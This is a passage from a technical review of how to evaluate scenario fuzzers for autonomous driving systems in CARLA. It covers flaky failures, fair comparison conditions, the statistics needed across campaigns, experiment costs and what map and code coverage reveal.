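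Physics can be inaccurate even with a fixed time step. CARLA can divide each time step into smaller physics steps, and a newer edition of CARLA's *Synchrony and time-step* shows that results converge only when these physics steps are 0.01 seconds or shorter. A 0.05-second time step therefore needs at least five physics steps. With fewer, CARLA may repeat an inaccurate drive exactly.

These settings don't remove all the variation. Amini and colleagues used them and still found flaky scenarios. In *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026), five runs with the same traffic seed produced two different outcomes, with CARLA driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2. The runs matched exactly until a collision, which fits Chance and colleagues' results. Synchronous mode also doesn't control the order in which Autoware's modules exchange messages.

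Limiting the computer's load helps reduce the remaining variation. Chance and colleagues kept deviations below 1 centimetre by holding the load to 75% and ignoring everything after a collision. The 75% limit is specific to one computer, so other testers need to find their own. Giving the simulator priority over other programs reduced the variation on a busy machine but didn't eliminate it. Load matters in fuzzing because testers often run several simulators at once to save time, as Kim and colleagues did with DriveFuzz.

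Ignoring everything after a collision means the tester misses any later violations. It also doesn't prevent differences between runs that begin before the collision.

### Rerunning failures

Osikowicz and colleagues recommend checking a set-up before the main experiment by running at least 30 scenarios ten times each. At five minutes a run, that takes 25 hours. Ideally, they would also rerun every scenario in the experiment, but they acknowledge that this may take too long. Yang and colleagues' five fuzzers spent 200 hours finding 1,186 unique violations on InterFuser. Rerunning each violation ten times, at two minutes a run, would take about 395 hours.

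Reruns give only a rough estimate of how often a scenario fails. If it fails in 3 of 10 runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. Regression tests have the same problem. A scenario that fails 30% of the time still has a 17% chance of passing five runs in a row after a software update that fixed nothing.

Some failures that don't repeat are still worth keeping. Amini and colleagues watched videos of 40 flaky scenarios and found only one with a physically impossible run, in which the streets disappeared. In 11 others, a car became unstable, for example by suddenly spinning. The remaining 28 showed ordinary driving with small differences between runs, some of which determined whether the car crashed.

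Failures can also be intermittent outside CARLA. In the DeFT study, Huai and colleagues tested Apollo in SimControl with eight test generators, including DriveFuzz and AV-Fuzzer. They found 658 collisions and reran each one nine times. Each rerun reproduced 86% to 91% of the collisions, but only 471 (72%) recurred in all nine. These figures cover only scenarios that produced a collision on the first run, so they don't measure how many failures that run missed.

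### Predicting which scenarios are flaky

Amini and colleagues trained classifiers to predict from a single run whether a scenario is flaky, meaning that its scores vary between runs. At least 89% of the scenarios that the best classifiers flagged were flaky, and these classifiers found between 76% and 93% of all flaky scenarios. A search can then rerun only the flagged scenarios. For Pylot, this reduced the number of simulations from 10,000 to 3,631. The scenarios this search found were more dangerous than those found with one run each, but less dangerous than those found with ten.

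The training data took far more time than this saved. Amini and colleagues trained each classifier on 1,000 scenarios, each run ten times. For Pylot, at 5.6 minutes a run, that is about 930 hours of simulation. They trained a separate classifier for each combination of simulator and ADS, because they expected predictions not to carry over. The method therefore makes sense only for a team that will test the same set-up many times.

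### Replaying the messages

CARLA's *Core concepts* says the simulator's recorder can re-enact a simulation exactly. That is useful for watching a crash again. But the replay repeats recorded movements rather than letting the ADS drive, so it can't show whether a software change has fixed the fault.

DeFT reruns part of the ADS instead. It works as follows:

1. It records the messages that Apollo's modules exchange during a drive.
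2. For each path that the planner produced, it estimates when the planner read its inputs and which messages it had received by then.
3. It gives those messages to the planner again, without running the simulator.
4. It compares the new path with the original.

DeFT reproduced 97% of planned paths exactly (224,888 of 231,463). Rerunning the whole scenario reproduced an average of only 1,116. DeFT also reproduced the faulty path behind all 658 collisions every time, and took 44% to 78% less time than rerunning scenarios until they failed again. In a smaller test on Autoware, it reproduced most paths exactly.

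This gives developers a repeatable test for a failure that may otherwise appear only once in many drives. But the test covers only the planner. If a developer changes the planner and the faulty path disappears, the new path could lead to a different crash, and only a new simulation would reveal it. DeFT also depends on messages between modules, so in its present form it wouldn't work for an end-to-end system.

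### Making a flaky failure smaller

A failing scenario usually contains details that are irrelevant to the failure. Delta debugging removes parts of a failing test one at a time and keeps each smaller version that still fails. This procedure is unreliable for flaky scenarios. Suppose a scenario fails in 30% of runs, and a tester removes a distant pedestrian who played no part in the failure. The next run has a 70% chance of passing, which would make the pedestrian look essential.

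In *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026) run each smaller version of a failing test several times and compare its failures statistically with those of the original. Their faster methods accept some reductions provisionally and undo them if a later check fails. They found that the smaller tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals, because the removed parts had been adding random variation.

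They tested a lift system, a small rover and a robot arm, but not a self-driving car. Removing irrelevant traffic from a CARLA scenario might make a failure more repeatable in the same way. Shortening the route is riskier, because the car may reach the dangerous spot at a different speed or in a different position. The failure could then disappear even though the removed road had nothing to do with the fault.

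## What must be held equal and repeated in a fair comparison?

A single setting for counting collisions once made random search look far worse than MORLOT, a published method for testing driving systems. MORLOT uses reinforcement learning to control a vehicle, a pedestrian and the weather around the ego vehicle. Haq and colleagues introduced it in 2023 and reported that it beat random search. Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues repeated the experiment in CARLA, with TransFuser as the ADS, in *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024). They found that every collision CARLA's sensors registered counted for MORLOT, but by default a collision counted for random search only if the calculated distance between the two objects fell to zero. In most collisions, that distance stayed slightly above zero.

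The table shows the average number of violations per four-hour campaign, over 20 campaigns for each method and route.

| Route | MORLOT | Random search, distances only | Random search, with sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 6.15 | 1.70 | 6.20 |
| Left turn | 16.35 | 5.50 | 15.35 |
| Right turn | 5.45 | 1.10 | 5.30 |

With the same sensors, random search matched MORLOT. Giamattei and colleagues found a likely reason in how MORLOT stores what it learns. It keeps a table with an entry for each situation, but it describes a situation by 19 measurements at full precision, so the same one almost never recurs. When they replaced the table with a neural network and searched only for collisions with the vehicle in front, the new version found about twice as many as random search on two routes but fewer on the left turn.

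### A baseline without the clever part

A random baseline is most useful if it differs from the fuzzer in only one respect. In *SoK*, Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024) reviewed 150 papers on software fuzzing and tried to reproduce the results of eight. One of the eight introduced DARWIN, a fuzzer that uses an evolutionary algorithm to decide which mutations to apply. Schloegel and colleagues replaced that algorithm with random choices, changed nothing else and found no significant difference in code coverage.

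For a driving fuzzer, the equivalent baseline uses the same seeds, mutations and oracles but picks the next scenario to mutate at random. A second baseline could draw a new random scenario for every drive, which would test whether mutation helps. Yang and colleagues included neither, so their results rank five published fuzzers against each other but can't show whether SAMOTA, which had the lowest average on all three driving systems, is better than either baseline.

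### Versions, seeds and traffic

Comparing a fuzzer with an outdated version of a rival can exaggerate the new fuzzer's advantage. FuzzJIT's developers reported that their fuzzer for web browsers' compilers covered 16% to 33% more code than an earlier one, Fuzzilli. Schloegel and colleagues found that FuzzJIT covered 2% to 12% less, and suspect that the original comparison used an old version of Fuzzilli. Driving researchers have more versions to keep the same, including those of the ADS and its model weights, CARLA, the map files and the software that connects CARLA to the ADS. Some violations come from bugs in CARLA, so a fuzzer tested on a later release might report fewer violations only because those bugs had been fixed.

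Unequal seeds can decide a comparison before any fuzzing starts. In the published files of another fuzzer, PolyFuzz, Schloegel and colleagues found 58 seed files for PolyFuzz on one program and 39 for its rival. Before fuzzing, PolyFuzz's seeds already reached 814 branches, while the rival's reached 218. PolyFuzz's developers said they had given every fuzzer the same seeds, but they hadn't kept the sets, so nobody can check. For others to be able to check the seeds in driving tests, researchers need to publish complete scenes, not just routes.

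Fuzzers should also be compared under the same traffic limits, such as those on starting distance, speed and illegal manoeuvres. MemLock is a fuzzer that looks for programs that run out of memory. Its developers had lowered one test program's memory limit without mentioning it in their paper, and Schloegel and colleagues could reproduce the crashes only with the lower limit. A driving fuzzer gets a similar advantage if it can place an NPC closer to the ego vehicle than other fuzzers can, or make it drive faster. But researchers shouldn't equalise everything about the traffic, because a rule against adding or removing vehicles during the drive, for example, would leave little of TM-Fuzzer to test.

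Differences in oracles cause the most direct errors, as MORLOT's case shows. Using the same detectors for every fuzzer, including the random baseline, solves most of the problem.

### Hardware and crashes

The containers that Yang and colleagues used stop a fuzzer from exceeding its share of the computer's resources, but Schloegel and colleagues warn that containers on one machine still share the operating system's kernel, which can slow some of them down. In CARLA, a heavily loaded machine can also change how the cars drive. It is safer to run the same number of simulators throughout and, if there are several machines, to rotate the fuzzers between them.

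Yang and colleagues moved the simulation into a separate component so that CARLA's crashes would not end a campaign. Researchers still have to decide whether the clock runs during a restart, and whether the fuzzer repeats or skips the interrupted scenario. If one fuzzer's crowded scenes crash CARLA 20 times in 10 hours and each restart takes three minutes, that fuzzer loses an hour, or 10% of its time budget. A tester using the tool would lose that hour too, so the clock should probably keep running if the scenarios cause the crashes. If the crashes are unrelated to the fuzzer, stopping the clock is fairer. Either way, the results should include the number of restarts.

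### Equal time or equal numbers of drives?

Which fuzzer ranks higher can depend on whether they get the same number of hours or the same number of drives. Suppose fuzzer A runs shorter drives, but a larger share of fuzzer B's drives fail. B will find more failures in the same number of drives, but A may find more in the same number of hours because it completes more drives.

| | Fuzzer A | Fuzzer B |
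|---|---|---|
| Time per drive | 2 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Share of drives that fail | 10% | 14% |
| Failures in 10 hours | 30 | 28 |
| Failures in 200 drives | 20 | 28 |

The same thing happens with real fuzzers. In Wang and colleagues' 2024 study, a larger share of drives failed with DriveFuzz and its own seeds than with ScenarioFuzz, so DriveFuzz would have found more failures in the same number of drives. But ScenarioFuzz's drives were shorter, and it found about twice as many failing scenarios in the same time.

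Equal time is the better basis for choosing a tool, because testers pay for hours of computing. Comparing tools on equal numbers of inputs also hides how slow a search is. Narimani, Rogova and colleagues (2026), in *POZZER*, make this objection to earlier work on fuzzers that, like theirs, guide the search by measuring a device's power consumption. Their fuzzer ran about 26 inputs a second, while a version without the guidance ran nearly 70. They gave both versions 12 hours, and the guided one still covered more code in 26 of 30 tests.

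The number of drives is still worth reporting, since it lets readers distinguish a fuzzer that searches well from one that merely runs more scenarios. Yang and colleagues don't report it for their campaigns, so readers can't tell how much of TM-Fuzzer's lead in Town05 came from running scenarios faster.

Preparation time should count as well. Schloegel and colleagues found eight papers that divided computing resources unfairly, and in four of them the new fuzzer had extra, uncounted time to prepare. The same problem affects driving fuzzers. Extracting ScenarioFuzz's seeds takes only minutes, but collecting SimADFuzz's training data could take more than five times as long as the test itself. A team that will reuse a trained model in many campaigns can divide the preparation time among them, as long as it reports how.

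### When should the clock stop?

On InterFuser, ScenarioFuzz was ahead after 5 hours, but TM-Fuzzer was ahead after 10. The table gives the average number of unique violations Yang and colleagues recorded in each half of the campaigns.

| Fuzzer | First 5 hours | Next 5 hours | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| TM-Fuzzer | 58.5 | 26.5 | 85 |
| ScenarioFuzz | 61 | 12.25 | 73.25 |
| DriveFuzz | 36.25 | 26.75 | 63 |
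| AV-Fuzzer | 30 | 18.5 | 48.5 |
| SAMOTA | 20.75 | 6 | 26.75 |

ScenarioFuzz's lead at 5 hours was small and could have been luck, but it slowed down a lot afterwards. DriveFuzz, in third place, found as many violations in the last 5 hours as TM-Fuzzer did. If DriveFuzz and ScenarioFuzz had both continued at their rates from those 5 hours, DriveFuzz would have passed ScenarioFuzz and taken second place after another three and a half hours. Rates usually fall, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that 10 hours wasn't long enough to settle the order.

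A clearer example comes from software fuzzing. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, Klees and colleagues ran AFL and AFLFast on the program nm, starting from three sample files. The median number of crashes was 0 for AFL and 4 for AFLFast after 6 hours, but 14 for AFL and 8 for AFLFast after 24 hours. Both differences were statistically significant, so a researcher could have concluded that either fuzzer was better, with statistical support, by choosing when to stop.

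Klees et al. and Schloegel et al. both recommend running each fuzzer for at least 24 hours. That number doesn't transfer directly to driving, where each test takes far longer. *Evaluating Feedback-Driven Black-Box Processes via Stochastic Modeling and Simulation* (2026) also found that the necessary duration varied between programs. The curve of violations over time is a better guide, and researchers should publish it. If the leading fuzzers' curves are still rising at different rates when the budget runs out, the ranking applies only to that budget. Researchers should choose the budget before they see any results, so that they don't stop at a convenient moment.

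### How equal conditions can distort a comparison

If a fuzzer's main contribution is its seeds, a comparison with shared seeds leaves that contribution out. ScenarioFuzz normally starts from its own map regions, but in Yang and colleagues' comparison it had to start from their generated scenarios. In Wang and colleagues' study, more than half of ScenarioFuzz's advantage over DriveFuzz came from the seeds. Yang and colleagues' comparison therefore fairly tests ScenarioFuzz's search, but not ScenarioFuzz as people would normally use it.

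Moving a fuzzer to a new simulator can also change it. The comparison uses a version of AV-Fuzzer rewritten for CARLA, taken from ScenarioFuzz's code repository, so ScenarioFuzz's developers wrote the version of a competing tool. Nothing suggests that they weakened it, but people usually know their own tool better than a rival's. Schloegel and colleagues found a case where such a rewrite probably went wrong. DARWIN's developers ported an older fuzzer, MOpt, and seem to have accidentally limited the mutations it could use. MOpt did badly in the DARWIN paper, but Schloegel and colleagues saw no such weakness when they ran it themselves.

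Even a careful port of a fuzzer can fail for unknown reasons. In *InterceptFuzz*, Siroš, Singelée and Preneel (2026) adapted AFLNet, a well-known fuzzer for network software, to programs that simulate a whole network internally. They gave every fuzzer the same recorded traffic and the same way of delivering messages, tried several ways of helping AFLNet recognise the program's state, and kept the best. On OpenThread, software for home devices, AFLNet reached a median of 4,323 code branches, while a simple baseline that joins messages into one long input reached 6,603. Siroš and colleagues don't know why AFLNet performed poorly, so the result is weak evidence against the original tool.

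A ported fuzzer should first reproduce a result from the original. That is difficult for AV-Fuzzer because its original simulator is no longer maintained. Researchers can at least compare the port's parts with the published design, for example by counting how often it swaps NPCs between scenarios and checking whether it restarts when progress stops.

Requiring equal conditions also excludes tools that are hard to adapt, such as AutoFuzz. Leaving it out was reasonable, but doing so favours fuzzers with adaptable code. AutoFuzz's absence is not evidence of how well it searches.

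### Two experiments instead of one

One experiment can't show both which search is better and which complete tool is better. Running two separates the questions.

| | Shared seeds | Own seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which fuzzer makes better use of the same starting scenarios? | Which complete tool finds more? |
| Starting scenarios | The same complete scenes for every fuzzer | Whatever each tool normally uses or creates |
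| Time spent preparing seeds | Outside the budget, since all fuzzers share the result | Inside the budget |
| Tools tied to their own scenarios | Left out | Included, if the shared detectors can check their drives |

Both comparisons use the same ADS, maps, detectors, hardware, traffic limits and total time. If ScenarioFuzz wins with its own seeds but only ties with shared ones, its advantage comes from its seeds, and another fuzzer might benefit from them. Researchers can test that by giving the seeds to another fuzzer, as Wang and colleagues did with DriveFuzz.

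In the second experiment, a tool may reject seeds that the ADS can't complete, as DriveFuzz does. Researchers should then count violations from the trial drives on those seeds separately. Otherwise, a tool that rejects them would look worse than one that reports the same failures as discoveries.

### How many campaigns does each fuzzer need?

Suppose fuzzers A and B each run three campaigns, and all three of A's totals are higher than all three of B's. A rank-sum test (also called the Mann-Whitney U test) measures how surprising this would be if the fuzzers were equally good, using only the order of the six totals and not their sizes. A's totals can occupy three of the six places in 20 ways, which are all equally likely if the fuzzers are equally good. One fuzzer takes the top three places in only two of these, so the two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.10.

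With three campaigns per fuzzer, no result can have a lower p-value, however large the difference. Schloegel and colleagues illustrate this with coverage values of 1,000, 1,001 and 1,002 for one fuzzer and 1,205, 1,207 and 1,208 for another. The difference is obvious, but it can't be significant at the usual 0.05 level under this test. They recommend permutation tests as an alternative because these take the sizes of the values into account. However, with three campaigns each, a permutation test has the same 20 arrangements and therefore the same minimum p-value.

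The table gives the smallest possible two-sided p-values. The last column is for a paired test, which compares the fuzzers one shared dataset at a time.

| Campaigns per fuzzer | Rank-sum test | Paired test |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2/6 = 0.33 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 3 | 2/20 = 0.10 | 2/8 = 0.25 |
| 4 | 2/70 = 0.029 | 2/16 = 0.13 |
| 5 | 2/252 = 0.0079 | 2/32 = 0.063 |
| 6 | 2/924 = 0.0022 | 2/64 = 0.031 |
| 10 | 2/184,756 = 0.00001 | 2/1,024 = 0.0020 |

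Four campaigns per fuzzer are enough only if every one of A's totals is higher than every one of B's. If one of A's totals falls below just one of B's, the p-value doubles to 4/70, or 0.057. Yang and colleagues ran two campaigns per map for each fuzzer, so no rank-sum test on a single map could have been significant.

These counts refer to campaigns, not violations, so a campaign that finds 100 violations is still one result.

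Schloegel and colleagues recommend at least ten campaigns. Of the 150 papers they reviewed, 55% used fewer in at least one experiment and 63% used no statistical test. Another 15% used the rank-sum test with five campaigns or fewer. Klees and colleagues generally ran at least 30 campaigns, but none of the studies listed in *My Fuzzer Beats Them All!* ran that many.

Ten runs is a common compromise in driving research. *Handling Noise in Search-Based Scenario Generation for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) used ten because 30 would have taken too many resources, and *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also used ten. Fewer runs may sometimes be enough. In *Evaluating Feedback-Driven Black-Box Processes via Stochastic Modeling and Simulation*, cutting the number of campaigns from 20 to 5 didn't change the conclusions about which software fuzzers did better. But more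 runs are needed when fuzzers perform similarly. Klees and colleagues ran AFL and AFLFast 30 times each on an image program and found medians of 39 and 51 crashes, but the difference still wasn't statistically significant.

### Do shared seeds reduce the noise?

Shared seeds can make a comparison more precise as well as fairer. If one dataset is unusually difficult for the ADS, both fuzzers should find more violations with it, and the extra violations cancel out when one total is subtracted from the other. For fuzzers A and B, the rule is

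Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

Var is the variance, which measures how much a result differs between campaigns. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if the two fuzzers tend to do well on the same datasets.

Suppose each fuzzer's total has a variance of 100. With different seeds, the covariance is zero and the difference between two fuzzers' totals has a variance of 200. If shared seeds produce a covariance of 60, the variance of the difference falls to 100 + 100 − 120 = 80. Four paired campaigns are then about as precise as ten unpaired ones. However, a paired test has a higher minimum p-value, so it needs at least six pairs to go below 0.05.

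Pairing would have helped little in Yang and colleagues' experiment. Across all pairs of fuzzers, the average covariance between results from the two datasets for each map was about −1, while the average variance was about 54. These are rough estimates from two datasets per map, but they are plausible because a set of 100 scenarios from one generator mixes easy and difficult ones, so two such sets are about equally hard.

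Pairing should help more if the datasets differ on purpose. Researchers could replace ten similar sets of 100 scenarios with one set of roundabouts, another of crossroads, another with heavy traffic and so on, and run every fuzzer on each. They should also repeat some campaigns on the same dataset to show how much results vary by chance alone.

### How large is the difference?

A p-value doesn't show how much better one fuzzer is than another, or even which one is better. Narimani and colleagues write that their fuzzer's improvement was significant in 25 of 30 tests. Their table contains 25 significant differences, but two of them favour the unguided fuzzer, so the improvement was significant in 23 tests.

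Their table also gives an effect size, Â₁₂, which shows the direction of the difference. Â₁₂ is the probability that a random campaign of A beats a random campaign of B, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means no difference, 1 means A always wins and 0 means B always wins. It is calculated by comparing every campaign of A with every campaign of B. In Town05 on InterFuser, ScenarioFuzz found 70 and 61 violations and DriveFuzz found 62 and 64. ScenarioFuzz wins two of the four comparisons, so Â₁₂ is 0.5.

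Combining results from different maps can hide a large effect. TM-Fuzzer's four results on InterFuser were 54, 54, 113 and 119, and ScenarioFuzz's were 84, 78, 70 and 61. TM-Fuzzer wins 8 of the 16 comparisons, so Â₁₂ is again 0.5. But it lost every comparison in Town01 and won every one in Town05, so Â₁₂ is 0 for Town01 and 1 for Town05. Researchers should calculate Â₁₂ for each map. They should also report the difference in violations with a confidence interval, because Â₁₂ is 1 whether a fuzzer always wins by one violation or by fifty.

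Comparing many pairs of fuzzers raises the chance of a false discovery. Five fuzzers form ten pairs. If all five were equally good and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides 0.05 by the number of tests. For ten pairs, the limit becomes 0.005, and a rank-sum test needs at least six campaigns per fuzzer to reach it. Repeating the ten comparisons for each of Yang and colleagues' five combinations of ADS and map would produce 50 tests and a limit of 0.001, which requires at least seven campaigns per fuzzer.

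Another approach is to first run one test of whether any method differs from the rest, and compare pairs only if that test finds a difference. Giamattei and colleagues did this with a Friedman test followed by Dunn's test. Researchers who introduce a new fuzzer can reduce the number of tests by deciding in advance to compare it only with its best rival and random search.

### What would a full comparison cost?

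Suppose researchers add random search to Yang and colleagues' five fuzzers and keep their five combinations of ADS and map. They run ten 10-hour campaigns for each tool on each combination, then repeat the experiment, using shared seeds the first time and each tool's own seeds the second. Random search starts from random routes in the second experiment. The two experiments produce 60 groups of ten campaigns. To check for flaky failures, the researchers rerun 50 violations from each group ten times each, at two minutes a run.

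| Part | Calculation | Simulator hours |
|---|---|---|
| Shared seeds | 6 methods × 5 combinations × 10 campaigns × 10 hours | 3,000 |
| Own seeds | The same | 3,000 |
| Reruns | 60 groups × 50 violations × 10 runs × 2 minutes | 1,000 |
| Total | | 7,000 |

That is 14 times the 500 hours that Yang and colleagues used. Four simulators running without a break would take about 73 days. Campaigns of 24 hours would raise the total to 15,400 hours.

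Most teams can't run an experiment this large, but a smaller one can still give a clear answer. Testing a new fuzzer, its strongest rival and random search on one ADS and two maps, with ten 10-hour campaigns per method on each map, would take 3 × 2 × 10 × 10 = 600 hours. Yang and colleagues' comparison took about as long, and this experiment would give much better evidence on a narrower question. A 720-hour replication by Giamattei and colleagues was enough to overturn a published result.

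### What the shared platforms do

ADSFuzzEval and Drivora remove much of the engineering work, but they standardise different things.

| | ADSFuzzEval | Drivora |
|---|---|---|
| Driving systems | 3, and users can add others | 12, and users can add others |
| Testing methods | 5 | 5 |
| Starting scenarios | Complete scenes with traffic and weather | Ego route and map region |
| Detectors | Six shared detectors | Users can choose and customise them |
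| Computing | Containers with equal resources | Isolated containers that run in parallel |
| Simulator settings | Synchronous mode with a fixed time step | CARLA version chosen to suit each ADS |

ADSFuzzEval is closer to a finished experiment. It leaves each fuzzer's mutation rules and feedback score unchanged. Yang and colleagues have published their modified fuzzers and the scripts that make the datasets, so another team could add random search and repeat the campaigns.

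Drivora, by Cheng and colleagues, lets users replace the mutation, feedback, selection and oracle separately, which makes it easy to build a baseline that differs in only one part. They found that the number of scenarios run in a given time grew almost in proportion to the number of simulators. Each ADS runs with the version of CARLA it was made for. This doesn't affect a comparison of fuzzers on one ADS, but if two ADSs use different versions, the simulator could explain part of the difference in their results. Cheng and colleagues have published only a demonstration so far and plan a systematic comparison.

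With either platform, users still have to choose the budget, the number of campaigns, the statistical tests and how many failures to rerun.

### Checklist

- **Versions:** Fix and publish the versions of the ADS, model weights, CARLA, maps and every fuzzer.
- **Seeds:** Publish complete scenes. Test the search with shared seeds and the whole tool with its own.
- **Traffic:** Set common limits on NPC distance, speed and illegal manoeuvres.
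- **Detectors:** Apply the same ones to every method, including random search.
- **Ports:** Check a rewritten fuzzer against the original's design and results.
- **Computing:** Give every fuzzer the same resources and number of parallel simulators, and report restarts.
- **Budget:** Choose equal time in advance, include preparation, and report the number of drives and the curve over time.
- **Repeats:** Run at least ten campaigns per fuzzer, ADS and map, over several different datasets.
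- **Statistics:** Report Â₁₂ and the difference in violations for each map, and correct for the number of tests.
- **Flaky failures:** Rerun a random sample of violations from every fuzzer.

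## What do coverage and violation counts say about the driving system?

A fair comparison can show which fuzzer finds more violations, but developers also want to know whether the ADS is safe and how thoroughly a campaign tested it. To measure thoroughness, Yang and colleagues recorded how much of the map the ego vehicle visited and how much of the ADS's code ran.

### Map waypoint coverage

To calculate map waypoint coverage, Yang and colleagues placed a point every 5 metres along a map's roads. They matched each recorded position of the ego vehicle to the nearest point, marked that point as visited, and divided the number of visited points by the total. The table gives averages over the two datasets for each map.

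| ADS and map | AV-Fuzzer | DriveFuzz | SAMOTA | TM-Fuzzer | ScenarioFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterFuser, Town01 | 69.05% | 73.33% | 12.84% | 96.85% | 94.73% |
| LMDrive, Town01 | 26.72% | 66.04% | 20.52% | 45.23% | 62.89% |
| Autoware, Town01 | 50.89% | 90.94% | 69.54% | 91.81% | 97.10% |
| InterFuser, Town05 | 21.14% | 19.69% | 2.94% | 47.39% | 36.35% |
| LMDrive, Town05 | 20.28% | 14.86% | 20.42% | 24.08% | 29.03% |

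Every fuzzer covered less of Town05, which is larger and has a more complicated road network, so coverage percentages are only comparable within one map. When testing InterFuser, TM-Fuzzer had half as much coverage in Town05 as in Town01 but found more than twice as many violations.

Very low coverage can be a sign of a problem with a campaign. The planned routes in the Town05 seed datasets pass 46% to 49% of the map's points, but SAMOTA visited less than 3% with InterFuser. SAMOTA almost certainly didn't finish most of those routes, so giving every fuzzer the same seeds doesn't guarantee that every fuzzer completes the planned routes.

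DriveFuzz covered 91% of the points in Town01 with Autoware, although the planned routes pass only 67% to 68% of them. Yang and colleagues say that a fuzzer can exceed the planned coverage by moving a route's start or end, but that DriveFuzz does not change the route. Autoware may instead have taken different roads from the planned ones.

### Does coverage rise with violations?

Yang and colleagues argue that a fuzzer with higher coverage is likely to find more unique violations, because the car meets more difficult situations. They cite TM-Fuzzer on InterFuser, which had the highest average coverage over the two maps (72%) and the most violations.

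A rank correlation tests this claim on all five fuzzers. It is 1 if coverage and violations put the fuzzers in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite, and around 0 if they are unrelated. The formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² ÷ (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *d* is the difference between a fuzzer's two ranks and *n* is the number of fuzzers. For InterFuser in Town01, the ranks are:

| Fuzzer | Rank by coverage | Rank by violations | *d*² |
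|---|---|---|---|
| TM-Fuzzer | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| ScenarioFuzz | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| DriveFuzz | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| AV-Fuzzer | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| SAMOTA | 5 | 5 | 0 |

This gives ρ = 1 − (6 × 6) ÷ (5 × 24) = 0.7. With only five fuzzers, two unrelated measures would give a ρ of 0.7 or higher about 12% of the time.

The correlation is 0.8 for LMDrive in Town01, 0.9 for Autoware in Town01, 0.97 for InterFuser in Town05 and 0.6 for LMDrive in Town05. Five positive results make the relationship more believable, but they aren't independent because they all involve the same five fuzzers.

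The relationship between coverage and violation counts may also have a cause other than difficult roads. A fuzzer that completes more drives has more chances both to visit new points and to find violations, but Yang and colleagues don't report the number of drives. Their rule for duplicates also favours fuzzers that cover a wider area, because it never merges two violations 30 metres or more apart.

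### What a visited point leaves out

Coverage counts the points on the map that the ego vehicle has visited. It ignores traffic, speed, weather and how the car behaved, so a fuzzer could score 100% by driving everywhere in an empty town. Suppose the car drives down an empty street at 20 km/h, then again at 50 km/h while a van pulls out in front of it. The second drive is a much harder test, but it adds nothing to coverage because the car has already visited those points. Coverage also stops being informative as it nears 100%. ScenarioFuzz reached 97% of Town01 with Autoware, so further tests could have raised its score by at most three percentage points.

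The 2021 measure by Hu and colleagues, which inspired this one, can register more of the car's behaviour. According to Yang and colleagues, it divides the road into blocks 1 metre square. A car that swerves a metre to avoid a van reaches new blocks but probably passes the same 5-metre waypoints. Hu and colleagues also kept the car's start and destination fixed and changed only things like traffic, lights and weather, so a new block usually means the car reacted differently. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, new waypoints may only mean the fuzzer chose another route.

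### Code coverage

Code coverage barely differed between the five fuzzers.

| ADS | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| InterFuser | 32.40% (AV-Fuzzer) | 32.45% (DriveFuzz) |
| LMDrive | 40.07% (AV-Fuzzer, DriveFuzz, SAMOTA) | 40.12% (TM-Fuzzer, ScenarioFuzz) |
| Autoware | 13.35% (AV-Fuzzer, DriveFuzz, SAMOTA) | 14.30% (TM-Fuzzer) |

For InterFuser and LMDrive, the difference of 0.05 percentage points amounts to fewer than ten lines of code. The code of an end-to-end system collects sensor data, passes it to a neural network and sends out the resulting commands, whatever the traffic is doing. How the network drives depends on its weights, which code coverage doesn't measure. In InterFuser, DriveFuzz reached a line that AV-Fuzzer didn't, but that line only handles a missing compass reading, which comes from a known bug in CARLA and doesn't make the ADS fail.

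Autoware looks like a better candidate for code coverage because its planner is ordinary code. TM-Fuzzer led by 0.95 points, roughly 230 of the 24,000 or so lines that Yang and colleagues measured, but all five fuzzers covered the same share of perception (58.53%) and control (25.00%). In planning, four covered 11.12% and ScenarioFuzz covered 11.16%. The extra lines it reached handle a car that is going too fast.

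Most of TM-Fuzzer's extra lines were in system management programs that monitor the computer's processes and graphics card and warn of problems. Those lines may have run because the computer was overloaded rather than because the car had trouble driving. The published breakdown is also incomplete or contains an error, since TM-Fuzzer leads ScenarioFuzz by 0.6 points overall but by only 0.24 points in system management, and it trails in planning.

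Yang and colleagues conclude that code coverage has no clear relationship with violations. On Autoware, however, TM-Fuzzer and ScenarioFuzz lead on both measures, and the rank correlation between coverage and violations is about 0.78, almost the same as the average for map waypoint coverage. The better argument against code coverage is that the extra lines a fuzzer reaches may have little to do with driving, even when coverage ranks the fuzzers correctly.

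The small differences fit Kim and colleagues' earlier argument that code coverage soon levels off in an ADS. Hu and colleagues add that code coverage is better suited to finding programming bugs than to finding unsafe driving.

Yang and colleagues instead suggest that the results are flat because none of the five fuzzers is designed to raise code coverage. For modular systems, they encourage researchers to build fuzzers that favour scenarios reaching new code. Coverage may have room to improve, since about 89% of the planning code never ran. But some of that code may belong to features that no change in traffic can activate, and only a fuzzer designed to reach it could show how much is reachable. Such a fuzzer would gain little coverage on end-to-end systems.

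### Why violations don't give a crash rate

Fuzzers search for situations in which the ADS fails, so their violation counts aren't crash rates per kilometre of ordinary traffic. The counts also depend too much on the fuzzer to measure the ADS's safety. In 10-hour tests of InterFuser with the same seeds and detectors, TM-Fuzzer averaged 85 unique violations and SAMOTA averaged 27.

To calculate a crash rate, you multiply how often each situation occurs by the chance of a crash in it, and add up the results. The table gives two invented situations.

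| Situation | How often it occurs | Chance of a crash | Resulting crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A van blocks the lane in thick fog as a cyclist overtakes | Once in 10 million km | 100% | 1 in 10 million km |
| The car in front brakes | Once in 10 km | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million km |

Ordinary braking causes ten times as many crashes as the situation in the fog. But a fuzzer would find the fog crash on its first try and would need about 100,000 drives to expect one braking crash.

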